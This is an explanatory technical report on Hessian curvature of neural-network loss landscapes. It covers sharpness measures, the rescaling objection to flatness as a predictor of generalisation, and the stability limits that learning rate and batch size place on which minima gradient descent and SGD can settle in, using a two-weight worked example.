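# Curvature of the loss landscape and which solution a neural network converges to

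## Background: loss, curvature and a model with two weights

The loss landscape of a neural network is its loss, or error on the training data, viewed as a height over the space of all possible weight settings. Training adjusts the weights to move downhill. Many settings usually reach the same low loss, but they differ in how steeply the loss climbs when a weight changes. Curvature measures that steepness. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks in flat places, where the loss hardly changes, should do better on new data. Later work tied curvature to training, because it limits which step sizes work and which solutions training can reach.

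### Loss, gradient descent and batches

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by means of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Write θ for the whole list. The training data are m examples, each an input x with a desired output y. A formula ℓ scores how far the network's output for one example lies from y, and the training loss is the average score:

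L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A simple choice for ℓ is half the squared difference between the output and y, and the worked example below uses it.

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction of steepest climb, so gradient descent steps the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

η is the learning rate. Training is very slow if η is too small. If it is too large, a step may overshoot the minimum, and training may even diverge, according to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025).

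Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the training data at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples, called the batch. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the small batch as a compromise between single-example steps, which take little computation, and full-data steps, which are more stable. The estimate makes each update partly random, and this random part, called gradient noise, shrinks as the batch grows.

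The goal of training is a network that generalises well, meaning that its performance carries over to examples that training never used. The test loss is the same average as the training loss, taken over those unused examples. The update rule does not use the test loss, so if training favours solutions that generalise, it does so indirectly.

### Second derivatives and the Hessian

With one weight, school calculus is enough. The loss ½Sx² has its minimum at x = 0 and second derivative S everywhere, and a larger S means a narrower valley. Near any point, a smooth loss looks like a parabola whose height, slope and second derivative match its own. With many weights the same approximation, for a small change v in the weights, is

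L(θ + v) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·v + ½ vᵀHv

Here H is the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in weight i changes as weight j changes.

The table is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the curvature acts independently. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which is the second derivative of the loss along that direction. At a minimum the slope is zero, so moving a small distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs². An eigenvalue of 100 therefore raises the loss a hundred times as much as an eigenvalue of 1 over the same small distance. If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss does not rise at second order along that direction, and if it is negative, the loss curves downwards and the point is not a minimum.

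*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) uses "sharpness" to mean the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. This report does the same. Another summary of curvature is the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The Hessian H of a large network is too big to write out, since a billion weights would need a table of 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers can instead compute the product of H with a chosen direction v. They take the gradient a small distance ε ahead along v and the same distance behind, subtract the second from the first, and divide by 2ε. Repeated products recover the largest eigenvalues and the overall distribution of the rest. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) did this for language models with up to 100 billion weights. The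 Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero, according to a review by Huang and Deng (2026), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

### Why the minima form a set

Most of that mass near zero arises because the weights around a typical solution can be changed in many ways without changing the fit.

Suppose a network has n weights and must match m numbers exactly. Each match is one equation, or constraint, and an example with several output numbers gives one constraint for each. One equation in three unknowns usually defines a surface, and two define a curve. In general, m equations in n unknowns leave n − m dimensions free. A network with more weights than constraints is overparameterised. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that for smooth networks, possibly after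 an arbitrarily small change to the data, the weight settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension n − m, if any exist. At a typical point on this surface, the Hessian has m positive eigenvalues and n − m zero eigenvalues.

The qualifier "if there are any" is needed because Cooper's guarantee that a solution exists covers only networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, which is far wider than usual. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) places most real networks in a more mildly overparameterized regime, where less has been proved.

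The count n − m does not apply to some large language models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) tracked curvature in OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights whose main training stage ran through 4 trillion tokens (word pieces). The model had more than 500 tokens to predict for every weight, so n − m is far below zero and we should not expect an exact fit.

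Even so, its good solutions are not isolated points, because of symmetry. Many networks use rectified units (ReLU), which pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) points out that in such a network, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves the outputs exactly the same. Any other positive factor also works, so every solution lies on a continuous curve of equivalent ones. Language models have similar symmetries. In an attention layer, which relates the words of a text to each other, two of the weight matrices affect the result only through their product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) notes that any invertible change to one can be undone in the other. These symmetries hold for any data and any number of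 examples.

Counting dimensions does not show whether the whole set of solutions is connected. Swapping two neurons, with all their connections, also leaves the function unchanged, but it changes the weights abruptly rather than continuously. A layer with only just enough neurons for the task, say four, can therefore have 4! = 24 isolated copies of one solution. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that one extra neuron per layer connects all the copies. The spare neuron starts with an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of a working neuron. The outgoing weight then shifts gradually from the working neuron to the spare one, with the sum held constant. The old neuron is now spare, and the process can repeat until any two neurons have changed places, without the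 loss ever rising.

Huang and Deng cite Quynh Nguyen's proof that all global minima of sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLU, lie in one connected set. Global minima are not always connected, however. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) counted the connected pieces of the set of minima for purely linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices. They found 2 pieces for two layers and 4 for three, with the number doubling for each further layer. The smallest of these networks is simple enough to work through by hand.

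### A model with two weights

Take the model f(x) = abx, with weights a and b, and a single training example: input 1, desired output 1. The loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, reads such a product as a two-layer network with one neuron. The slopes are (ab − 1)b with respect to a, and (ab − 1)a with respect to b, so one step of gradient descent is

a ← a − η(ab − 1)b
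b ← b − η(ab − 1)a

where both updates use the old values.

The loss is zero exactly where ab = 1, a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative, matching the count of two pieces. Any path between the branches must cross a point where a or b is zero, and the loss there is ½. Moon (2026) notes in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* that the only other point where both slopes are zero is the origin. The origin is a saddle with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the loss falls towards the two branches and rises in the perpendicular direction.

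The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 in both off-diagonal entries, which equal 1 on the curve ab = 1. The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here a² + b², and multiply to its determinant, here a²b² − 1 = 0. So one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is a² + b². Their eigenvectors are (a, −b), which points along the curve, and (b, a), which is perpendicular to it.

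All these minima compute the same function, f(x) = x. Their sharpness is smallest where the weights are balanced, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and it has no upper bound:

| Minimum (a, b) | Sharpness a² + b² | Loss after a move of 0.1 along (b, a) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.022 |
| (4, 0.25) | 16.06 | 0.081 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.50 |

For the last column, the parabola gives ½λs², which is 0.010 in the first row and 0.50 in the last, so it approximates the loss well at this distance. The loss is steep at (10, 0.1) because the large weight a multiplies any error in b by ten.

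Products of two weights are common in real networks. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) studies scale vectors, which are lists of multipliers in large language models that act on other weights one by one. In its analysis with a squared loss, the Hessian splits into separate two-by-two blocks, one for each multiplier and its weight. The toy model here has no interaction between many such products and no variety in its data.

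### Three questions

In steep regions, a gradient step can overshoot and increase the loss. At (10, 0.2), the product of the weights is 2 and the loss is 0.5. One step from there with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to (9.98, −0.8) and raises the loss to about 40. From (1.414, 1.414), which has the same product and loss, a step with the same learning rate lowers the loss to 0.19. A step size that works well in one part of the landscape can therefore be too large in another. For each learning rate there is a sharpness, called the stability limit, above which gradient descent cannot settle. Real networks are more complicated because their curvature changes during training.

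If the steps are tiny, the starting point determines which of the equally good minima a run reaches. The quantity a² − b² then stays almost constant, so a run from (2, 1), where it equals 3, follows a fixed curve down to about (1.82, 0.55), a minimum of sharpness √13 ≈ 3.6. Larger steps weaken the starting point's influence. It follows from Gan's update equations that each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which for moderate steps pulls the weights towards balance and hence towards flatter minima. However, Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved that near the largest learning rate that still allows convergence, runs from starting points arbitrarily close together can end at minima of very different sharpness. Gradient noise, which this example leaves out, may also favour some minima over others.

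In the two-weight model, the curvature of the selected minimum gives no information about performance on new data, because minima with different curvature all give the same output for every input. Minima can also have the same curvature but perform differently on new data. Suppose a model with two inputs computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, input (1, 1) with desired output 1. Every setting with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits this example, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2 at all of them. But for the input (1, 0) the output is w₁, which can be any number. Any link between flatness and generalisation must therefore come from something more specific about real networks, their data or the way they are trained. Kalra and colleagues note that, in measurements so far, flatter solutions generalise better in some settings and worse in others.

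## What counts as flat: measures of curvature and the rescaling objection

Researchers define "flat" in several ways, and which of two minima is flatter can depend on the definition. Rescaling the weights can also change most of these measures without changing the network's outputs. A measure that changes in this way cannot by itself determine how well a network generalises.

### Five measures and two spectra

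Three measures of curvature at a minimum of the loss use the eigenvalues of the Hessian, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ: the largest eigenvalue λ₁, the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace), and the square root of the sum of their squares (the Frobenius norm). Two more measure how much the loss rises when the weights change. The worst-case rise is the largest increase that any change δ of length at most ρ can cause. The average rise is the mean increase over many draws of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ, added to every weight.

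The table applies all five measures to two invented minima, each with four weights. Minimum A has eigenvalues 10, 0, 0 and 0, and minimum B has eigenvalues 4, 4, 4 and 4.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λ₁ | 10 | 4 |
| Trace | Σλᵢ | 10 | 16 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σλᵢ²) | 10 | 8 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | max L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ρ²λ₁ | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average rise, ρ = 0.1 | mean of L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ρ²Σλᵢ | 0.05 | 0.08 |

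A is sharper by the largest eigenvalue, the Frobenius norm and the worst-case rise, and B is sharper by the other two measures. If B had 6s instead of 4s, it would also be sharper by the Frobenius norm (12 against 10), but A would still be sharper by the largest eigenvalue.

The largest eigenvalue doesn't measure curvature in the other directions. It would still be 10 if A's three zeros were 9s. The trace cannot distinguish one steep direction from many gentle ones. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, use the fact that the largest eigenvalue lies between the trace divided by n and the trace itself, but with a billion weights the upper bound is a billion times the lower one. The Frobenius norm gives large eigenvalues extra weight and discards the signs of all eigenvalues, which matters away from a minimum, where eigenvalues can be negative. It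 also determines how much the rise in loss varies from one draw of Gaussian noise to the next.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that sharpness should be measured by how uneven the eigenvalues are. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace, treat the results as probabilities and take the negative of their entropy. A scores 0 and B scores −log 4, so A is sharper. The measure ignores the overall size of the eigenvalues, so B's score would be the same if every eigenvalue were a hundred times larger.

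The two loss-based measures do not rely on the parabola, so they can detect a steep rise in the loss that begins some distance from the minimum. However, they depend on ρ, and which of two minima counts as flatter may change as ρ grows. The two measures also differ from each other where the slope is not zero. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that the worst-case rise there is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient, so for small ρ it mostly measures slope. Under random noise, the effect of the slope averages out because δ and −δ are equally likely. This difference matters in practice because large networks often stop training well short of a minimum.

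### Estimating curvature without the Hessian

Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue from products of H with a vector. The pseudocode in *PyHessian* (2019) starts with a random vector v of length 1 and computes the gradient g. It then differentiates the inner product g·v, a single number, with respect to the weights, which gives exactly Hv. Dividing Hv by its length gives the next v, and the loop repeats.

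The method works because the starting vector is a mixture of eigenvectors, and each multiplication by H scales each component by its own eigenvalue. If the top two eigenvalues are 10 and 5, the second component halves relative to the first with each multiplication, and after ten multiplications it is below a thousandth of its original relative size. The length of Hv then approximates the absolute value of the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value. Away from a minimum, this eigenvalue may be negative, and v·Hv gives its sign as well as its size.

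For the trace, the usual tool is Hutchinson's estimator. Draw a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and compute vᵀHv. Each diagonal entry of H enters multiplied by (±1)² = 1, and each off-diagonal entry enters with a random sign that averages to zero. In the two-weight model, the minimum (2, 0.5) has the Hessian

[0.25, 1; 1, 4]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The vector (1, 1) gives 6.25 and (1, −1) gives 2.25. Their average is 4.25, which is the trace. A large network has far too many sign patterns to try them all, so researchers average over a sample. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) uses 100 vectors. That is affordable for an occasional measurement but expensive at every training step, and *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace* (2022), which adds the estimated trace to the training objective,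 resorts to dropout to reduce the cost.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) uses a shortcut that estimates the trace from squared gradients of the network's log-probabilities. The shortcut is valid near a minimum if the network's probabilities are well calibrated.

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact formula for the last convolutional layer of an image classifier that averages over positions before assigning class probabilities. For one image the trace is

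Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

where pⱼ is the probability of class j and φ is the average input patch to the layer. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18‖φ‖², while 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.02‖φ‖². The more confident classifier looks nine times flatter on this image, even though both choose the same class.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that curvature can change much more than this without changing the outputs. Their argument for a ReLU network with one hidden layer is as follows.

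1. Multiply the first layer's weights by a positive number α and divide the second layer's by α. By the ReLU rescaling symmetry, the output stays the same for every input.
2. Two networks with the same output for every input have the same training loss and the same test loss.
3. The Hessian does change. Second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², those within the second layer grow by α², and the mixed ones stay as they were.
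4. At a minimum with a non-zero Hessian, at least one diagonal entry is positive. Call it γ and suppose it belongs to the first layer. After rescaling it equals γ/α², which exceeds any chosen number once α is small enough. If it belongs to the second layer, a large α does the same.
5. The largest eigenvalue is at least as big as any diagonal entry, so it grows without limit too, and so does the trace.

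Rescaling can therefore turn any such minimum into an arbitrarily sharp one that computes the same function. If network P generalises better than network Q, some rescaled copy of P is sharper than Q and still generalises better.

The two-weight model shows the argument in numbers. Going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is a rescaling with α = 10. The Hessians at the two points are

[1, 1; 1, 1] and [0.01, 1; 1, 100].

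The first diagonal entry shrinks by a factor of 100, the second grows by the same factor, and the off-diagonal entries do not change. The second entry accounts for nearly all of the rise in sharpness from 2 to 100.01.

The rescaling objection also applies to definitions that call a minimum sharp only if it has many steep directions. For deeper networks, Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has k weights, a rescaling can make at least r − k eigenvalues arbitrarily large together. The argument is simpler when sharpness is the worst-case rise in loss over a ball of fixed radius. Rescaling can shrink the first layer until its length equals the radius, and the ball then contains a network whose first layer is zero. That network's output does not depend on its input, so the worst-case loss is at least that of the best constant guess.

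Xu and colleagues extend the result from layer rescaling to a broad family of continuous symmetries, including inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers.

The objection proves that sharp copies exist, but not that training finds them. Dinh and colleagues themselves accept that the well-generalising minima found in practice had tended to be flatter. Rescaling also cannot always make a minimum flatter. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) is already as flat as a minimum can be, so rescaling can only sharpen it.

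Ordinary training choices can produce the same confusion without a constructed counterexample. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer image classifier with batches of 128 and of 8,192 examples and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times (7.4% against 11.1% without weight decay, 6.0% against 10.2% with it). Small batches mean more updates per pass through the data, so weight decay had shrunk the small-batch weights more, and a perturbation of fixed size is a larger fraction of a small weight. These networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread, so the scale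 of the preceding weights doesn't affect the function.

### Measures that survive rescaling

The most direct repair is to make each perturbation proportional to the weights that it disturbs. For their plots, Li and colleagues draw a random direction and then stretch or shrink it filter by filter (a filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel):

dᵢ ← dᵢ · ‖θᵢ‖ / ‖dᵢ‖

so that each filter in the direction d has the same length as the matching filter in the network. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, turned the idea into a measure called adaptive sharpness and proved that it does not change under any rescaling of weights that preserves the loss. In its element-wise form, it is the worst-case rise when the perturbation of each weight, divided by the size of that weight, forms a list of length at most ρ. In other words, it limits percentage changes instead of absolute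 ones.

In the two-weight model the invariance takes one line to verify. Change a to a(1 + u) and b to b(1 + v), with u² + v² ≤ ρ². At any minimum ab = 1, so the loss becomes

½((1 + u)(1 + v) − 1)² ≈ ½(u + v)².

The rise in loss does not depend on a or b. It is largest when u = v = ρ/√2, where it is about ρ² at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and everywhere else on the curve. Equivalently, multiplying each entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian by |wᵢ||wⱼ| gives the same matrix at every minimum, [1, 1; 1, 1], whose largest eigenvalue is 2.

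Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, reach a similar correction from the data side. A layer with weight matrix w receives features φ, the outputs of the layers before it. Changing the features from φ to φ + Aφ has the same effect as changing the weights from w to w + wA, so tolerance to proportional changes in the weights is also tolerance to changes in the features. Their measure, relative flatness, is

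κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · tr(Hₛₜ)

summed over all pairs of rows s and t of the weight matrix, where Hₛₜ holds the second derivatives with respect to those two rows. For the weight b in the toy model this is b² · a² = 1 at every minimum. Despite the name, a lower κ means a flatter solution.

Unlike the Hessian alone, κ can distinguish solutions with identical curvature. In the two-input model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, all solutions share one Hessian with trace 2, but κ equals 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 1 at (0.5, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 0). κ alone cannot determine whether (0.5, 0.5) predicts better, because that depends on the true outputs for other inputs. Petzka and colleagues' theorem linking κ to generalisation requires the correct label to stay the same in a small neighbourhood of each training example's features. In their synthetic experiments, the correlation between relative flatness and generalisation disappeared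 when labels violated this condition. κ also covers only one layer at a time.

A more geometric reply is to measure curvature relative to a metric, a matrix G that defines distance between nearby weight settings and transforms along with the curvature. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) does this by replacing H with G⁻¹H. For example, recording a weight in units ten times smaller makes its value ten times larger. The second derivative and G both fall by a factor of 100, so their ratio doesn't change. In general, a change of coordinates with Jacobian J turns G⁻¹H into J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

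This answers a second complaint by Dinh and colleagues, that one can change the landscape's shape at will by describing the same weights in different coordinates. It does not by itself answer the first complaint, because the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinate system. With ordinary distance (G equal to the identity), their sharpness is still 2 and 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave symmetries to later work.

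To handle symmetries as well, G must depend on what the network computes. The standard candidate is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predicted probabilities change as the weights change, so it applies only to models that output probabilities, as *Monge SAM* (2025) notes. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as tr(G⁻¹H) with this G and proves that this measure is invariant.

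The proof requires G to be invertible, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the Fisher matrix of an overparameterised network is not. In the toy model, for example, if we treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian at every minimum. The ratio is then 1 in the steep direction and 0/0 along the curve, so it is invariant but gives no information about the solution.

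In practice, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal entries and add a small constant to each denominator, and they acknowledge that the result is only approximately invariant. With a constant of 0.01, their formula gives 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1). These values are much closer than 2 and 100, but the lopsided solution now looks flatter.

Measures that are invariant to rescaling can still disagree about which solution is flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a network whose effective coefficients are products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ| and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. Both are invariant. Coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) have a sum of 1.6 and a maximum of 0.4, so the first solution is flatter by the sum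 and the second is flatter by the maximum. This is the same kind of disagreement as between spectra A and B. The sum is the better guide if the true relationship involves few inputs, and the maximum if it involves many, so the right choice depends on the data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports three measures side by side, including relative flatness.

Some symmetries are not element-wise scalings. Adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's final weight matrix changes all the class scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) shows that a flatness proxy can still change under this shift, and fixes this by taking the proxy's minimum over all equivalent weight settings. In attention layers, the symmetry involves invertible matrices that mix weights together, so adjusting each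 weight separately cannot remove it. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that a meaningful measure of sharpness in transformers must treat each family of equivalent settings as a single point.

### Raw curvature and the optimiser's steps

All these corrections are meant for comparing functions, but an optimiser works with the weights themselves. Di Carlo and colleagues reply to Dinh and colleagues that rescaling may make the Hessian a poor tool for studying generalisation, but the raw Hessian, not an invariant substitute, governs the dynamics of SGD.

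The minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same function and the same adaptive sharpness, but gradient descent behaves differently near them. If it starts a tiny distance e from either minimum in the steep direction, the slope is the sharpness times e, so one step with learning rate 0.1 changes the displacement from e to (1 − 0.1 × sharpness) · e. Near (1, 1) the new displacement is 0.8e, and the run approaches the minimum. Near (10, 0.1) it is about −9e, so the step lands on the other side of the minimum, nine times further away. The loss is constant along the curve that joins the two minima, so the gradient at a minimum does not move the parameters from the sharp one towards the flat one. The outcome of the second run depends on the size of its steps.

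## Which minima an optimiser can stay in

An optimiser can settle in a minimum only if its steps shrink small displacements from it. For plain gradient descent, this depends only on the sharpness of the minimum and the learning rate. Small-batch training adds a further requirement, because the loss at a minimum can curve gently on average but very sharply for individual examples.

### The limit for gradient descent

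The loss ½Sx² has slope Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

and t steps multiply the starting value by (1 − ηS)ᵗ. This shrinks towards zero if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which means that S lies between 0 and 2/η. If S is between 1/η and 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. Above 2/η, each step lands further away on the other side, and the run diverges.

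With many weights, the loss near a minimum is roughly quadratic, and the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The direction with the largest eigenvalue becomes unstable first, so that eigenvalue must be at most 2/η. Along a direction with eigenvalue zero, each step multiplies a displacement by 1, so it neither grows nor shrinks.

In the two-weight model with η = 0.5, the sharpness limit is 4. The minimum (1, 1) has sharpness 2 and a factor of 0, so one step removes almost all of a small displacement. The minimum (2, 0.5) has sharpness 4.25 and a factor of −1.125, so it is unstable. Starting from (2, 0.55), the error ab − 1 goes from 0.1 to −0.11, 0.12 and −0.13. The swings widen to about 0.2, then die away because the weights have moved along the valley to a flatter part. They settle near (1.86, 0.54), where the sharpness is about 3.8. The stability calculation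 correctly predicts that the weights leave (2, 0.5), but it cannot predict where they settle because it uses only the parabola at that point.

### Small batches and uneven curvature

A small-batch step depends on the curvature of the examples in the batch, which may differ from the average. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) illustrate this with one weight x and two examples. Near x = 0, both examples have loss x². Near x = 1, one has loss 0.1(x − 1)² and the other 1.9(x − 1)². Both minima have zero loss and average curvature 2, so full-batch gradient descent can settle in either if the learning rate η is below 1. The table shows how one step changes a small displacement from each minimum when η = 0.7.

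| Minimum | Curvature of each example | Full-batch factor | Single-example factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 2 and 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 and −0.4 |
| x = 1 | 0.2 and 3.8 | −0.4 | 0.86 and −1.66 |

One step on each example multiplies the distance from x = 1 by 0.86 × 1.66 ≈ 1.43, so training on one example at a time moves away from x = 1. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a run that started 0.00001 from x = 1 converged to x = 0.

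E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, give the general calculation for one weight. Let the examples have curvatures with mean a and standard deviation s. A step on one random example multiplies the squared displacement, on average, by

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²

and stability requires this to be at most 1. Gradient descent has only the first term. The second term alone forces s ≤ 1/η, and the full condition is η ≤ 2a/(a² + s²). At x = 1, a is 2 and s is 1.8, so the largest stable learning rate is about 0.55, against 1 for full batches.

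The spread s is the non-uniformity of the minimum. With many weights, Wu and colleagues define it as the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the average of Hᵢ² minus H², where Hᵢ is the Hessian for example i and H is the average of the Hᵢ. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the variance by a factor of about B, so the limit on s rises to roughly √B/η when the batch is a small part of the data. A higher learning rate therefore lowers the limits on both sharpness and non-uniformity, while a smaller batch lowers only the limit on non-uniformity. With more than one weight, their theorem shows that its condition is sufficient for stability, but not that it is necessary.

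Curvature easily differs between examples. If the two-weight model is trained on several examples whose desired output equals their input x, each example has curvature x²(a² + b²) at a minimum, so an example with input 3 has nine times the curvature of one with input 1.

Whether SGD can stay in a minimum depends on the directions of the individual examples' curvature as well as its size. Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues (2024), in *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry*, compare two extremes. If all examples have the same Hessian, the choice of batch makes no difference. At the other extreme, suppose that each of 1,000 examples has curvature 1 only along its own direction. The average Hessian then has eigenvalues of 1/1,000, and gradient descent is stable for learning rates up to 2,000. A single-example step applies the full curvature of 1 in one direction and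 leaves the others unchanged, so the average squared displacement from the minimum grows for any learning rate above 2.

Dexter and colleagues turn this into a test for instability. With m examples, small-batch training diverges if the sharpness exceeds

(σ/η) · √(B/(m − B))

where σ is a measure of how much the examples' curvatures overlap. The test assumes that the point is a minimum for every example separately. It also covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, provided that the training targets stop slightly short of full certainty. Without that adjustment, a classifier that fits its data perfectly has no minimum at finite weights, so there is nothing to test.

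### Switching from full batches to small ones

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with 898,510 weights and 1,000 images of clothing. They trained it with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.1, for which the sharpness limit is 20, and reached a solution with sharpness 19.7. Another solution, for data with 200 extra randomly labelled images, had sharpness 19.9. Both were just inside the limit, but their non-uniformities were 45.2 and 51.7.

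They then continued from these solutions with small batches at the same learning rate. The network left its minimum with batches of one and four, where the non-uniformity limits are about 10 and 20, but stayed with batches of 100, where the limit is about 100. It also left under full-batch training when they raised the learning rate to 0.3 or 0.5, which lowers the sharpness limit to 6.7 or 4.

The departures took only a few steps. Training accuracy fell abruptly, sharpness dropped, and the network then fitted the data again in a flatter region. This speed is evidence for instability over the older explanation, in which noise slowly pushes the weights over a barrier and the expected wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height. An unstable displacement grows by a roughly constant factor per step, so escape doesn't depend on a rare sequence of random pushes. Test accuracy rose slightly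 after the move to batches of four, from 71.4% to 72.4% with the random labels and from 80.0% to 80.4% without them.

The limit also depends on the update rule. Some optimisers multiply the gradient by the inverse of a matrix D, and the stability condition then applies to the eigenvalues of D⁻¹H instead of those of the Hessian H. If D is close to H, as in methods modelled on Newton's, these eigenvalues are close to 1 in every curved direction, so almost any minimum is stable for learning rates up to 2. Wu and colleagues found a minimum with one such method, L-BFGS, and when they continued training from it with well-tuned gradient descent and SGD, both moved to flatter solutions.

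### Limits on the Frobenius norm and the trace

Non-uniformity takes a lot of computation because it involves the Hessian of every example. Two later results need only the average Hessian. Both assume squared-error loss, a model that fits every training example exactly, and a run close enough to the minimum for a parabola to approximate the loss well.

*The alignment property of SGD noise* (Wu, Wang and Su, 2022) relates the direction of the noise to the curvature of the loss. For squared error, the gradient for example i is the error on that example times gᵢ, the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. At a zero-loss minimum, the Hessian H is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, so the same vectors gᵢ determine both the directions of high curvature and the directions of the noise. If the errors are roughly unrelated to the gᵢ, the covariance of the noise is about 2L·H for batches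 of one, where L is the current loss. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and it fades as the loss approaches zero.

The stability argument has three steps:

1. Near the minimum, noise alone makes the expected loss after the next step at least (η²/2B) · tr(HC), where C is the single-example noise covariance.
2. If the alignment between noise and curvature has strength at least μ, this is at least μη²‖H‖²/B times the current loss, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm. The value μ = 1 corresponds to the approximation C = 2L·H.
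3. If that multiplier exceeds 1, the expected loss grows exponentially. Stability therefore requires

‖H‖ ≤ (1/η) · √(B/μ)

which is of order √B/η. With η = 0.1, B = 4 and μ = 1, the limit is 20 however many weights the network has. The gradient-descent limit on sharpness alone would allow a Frobenius norm of up to 20,000 in a network with a million weights.

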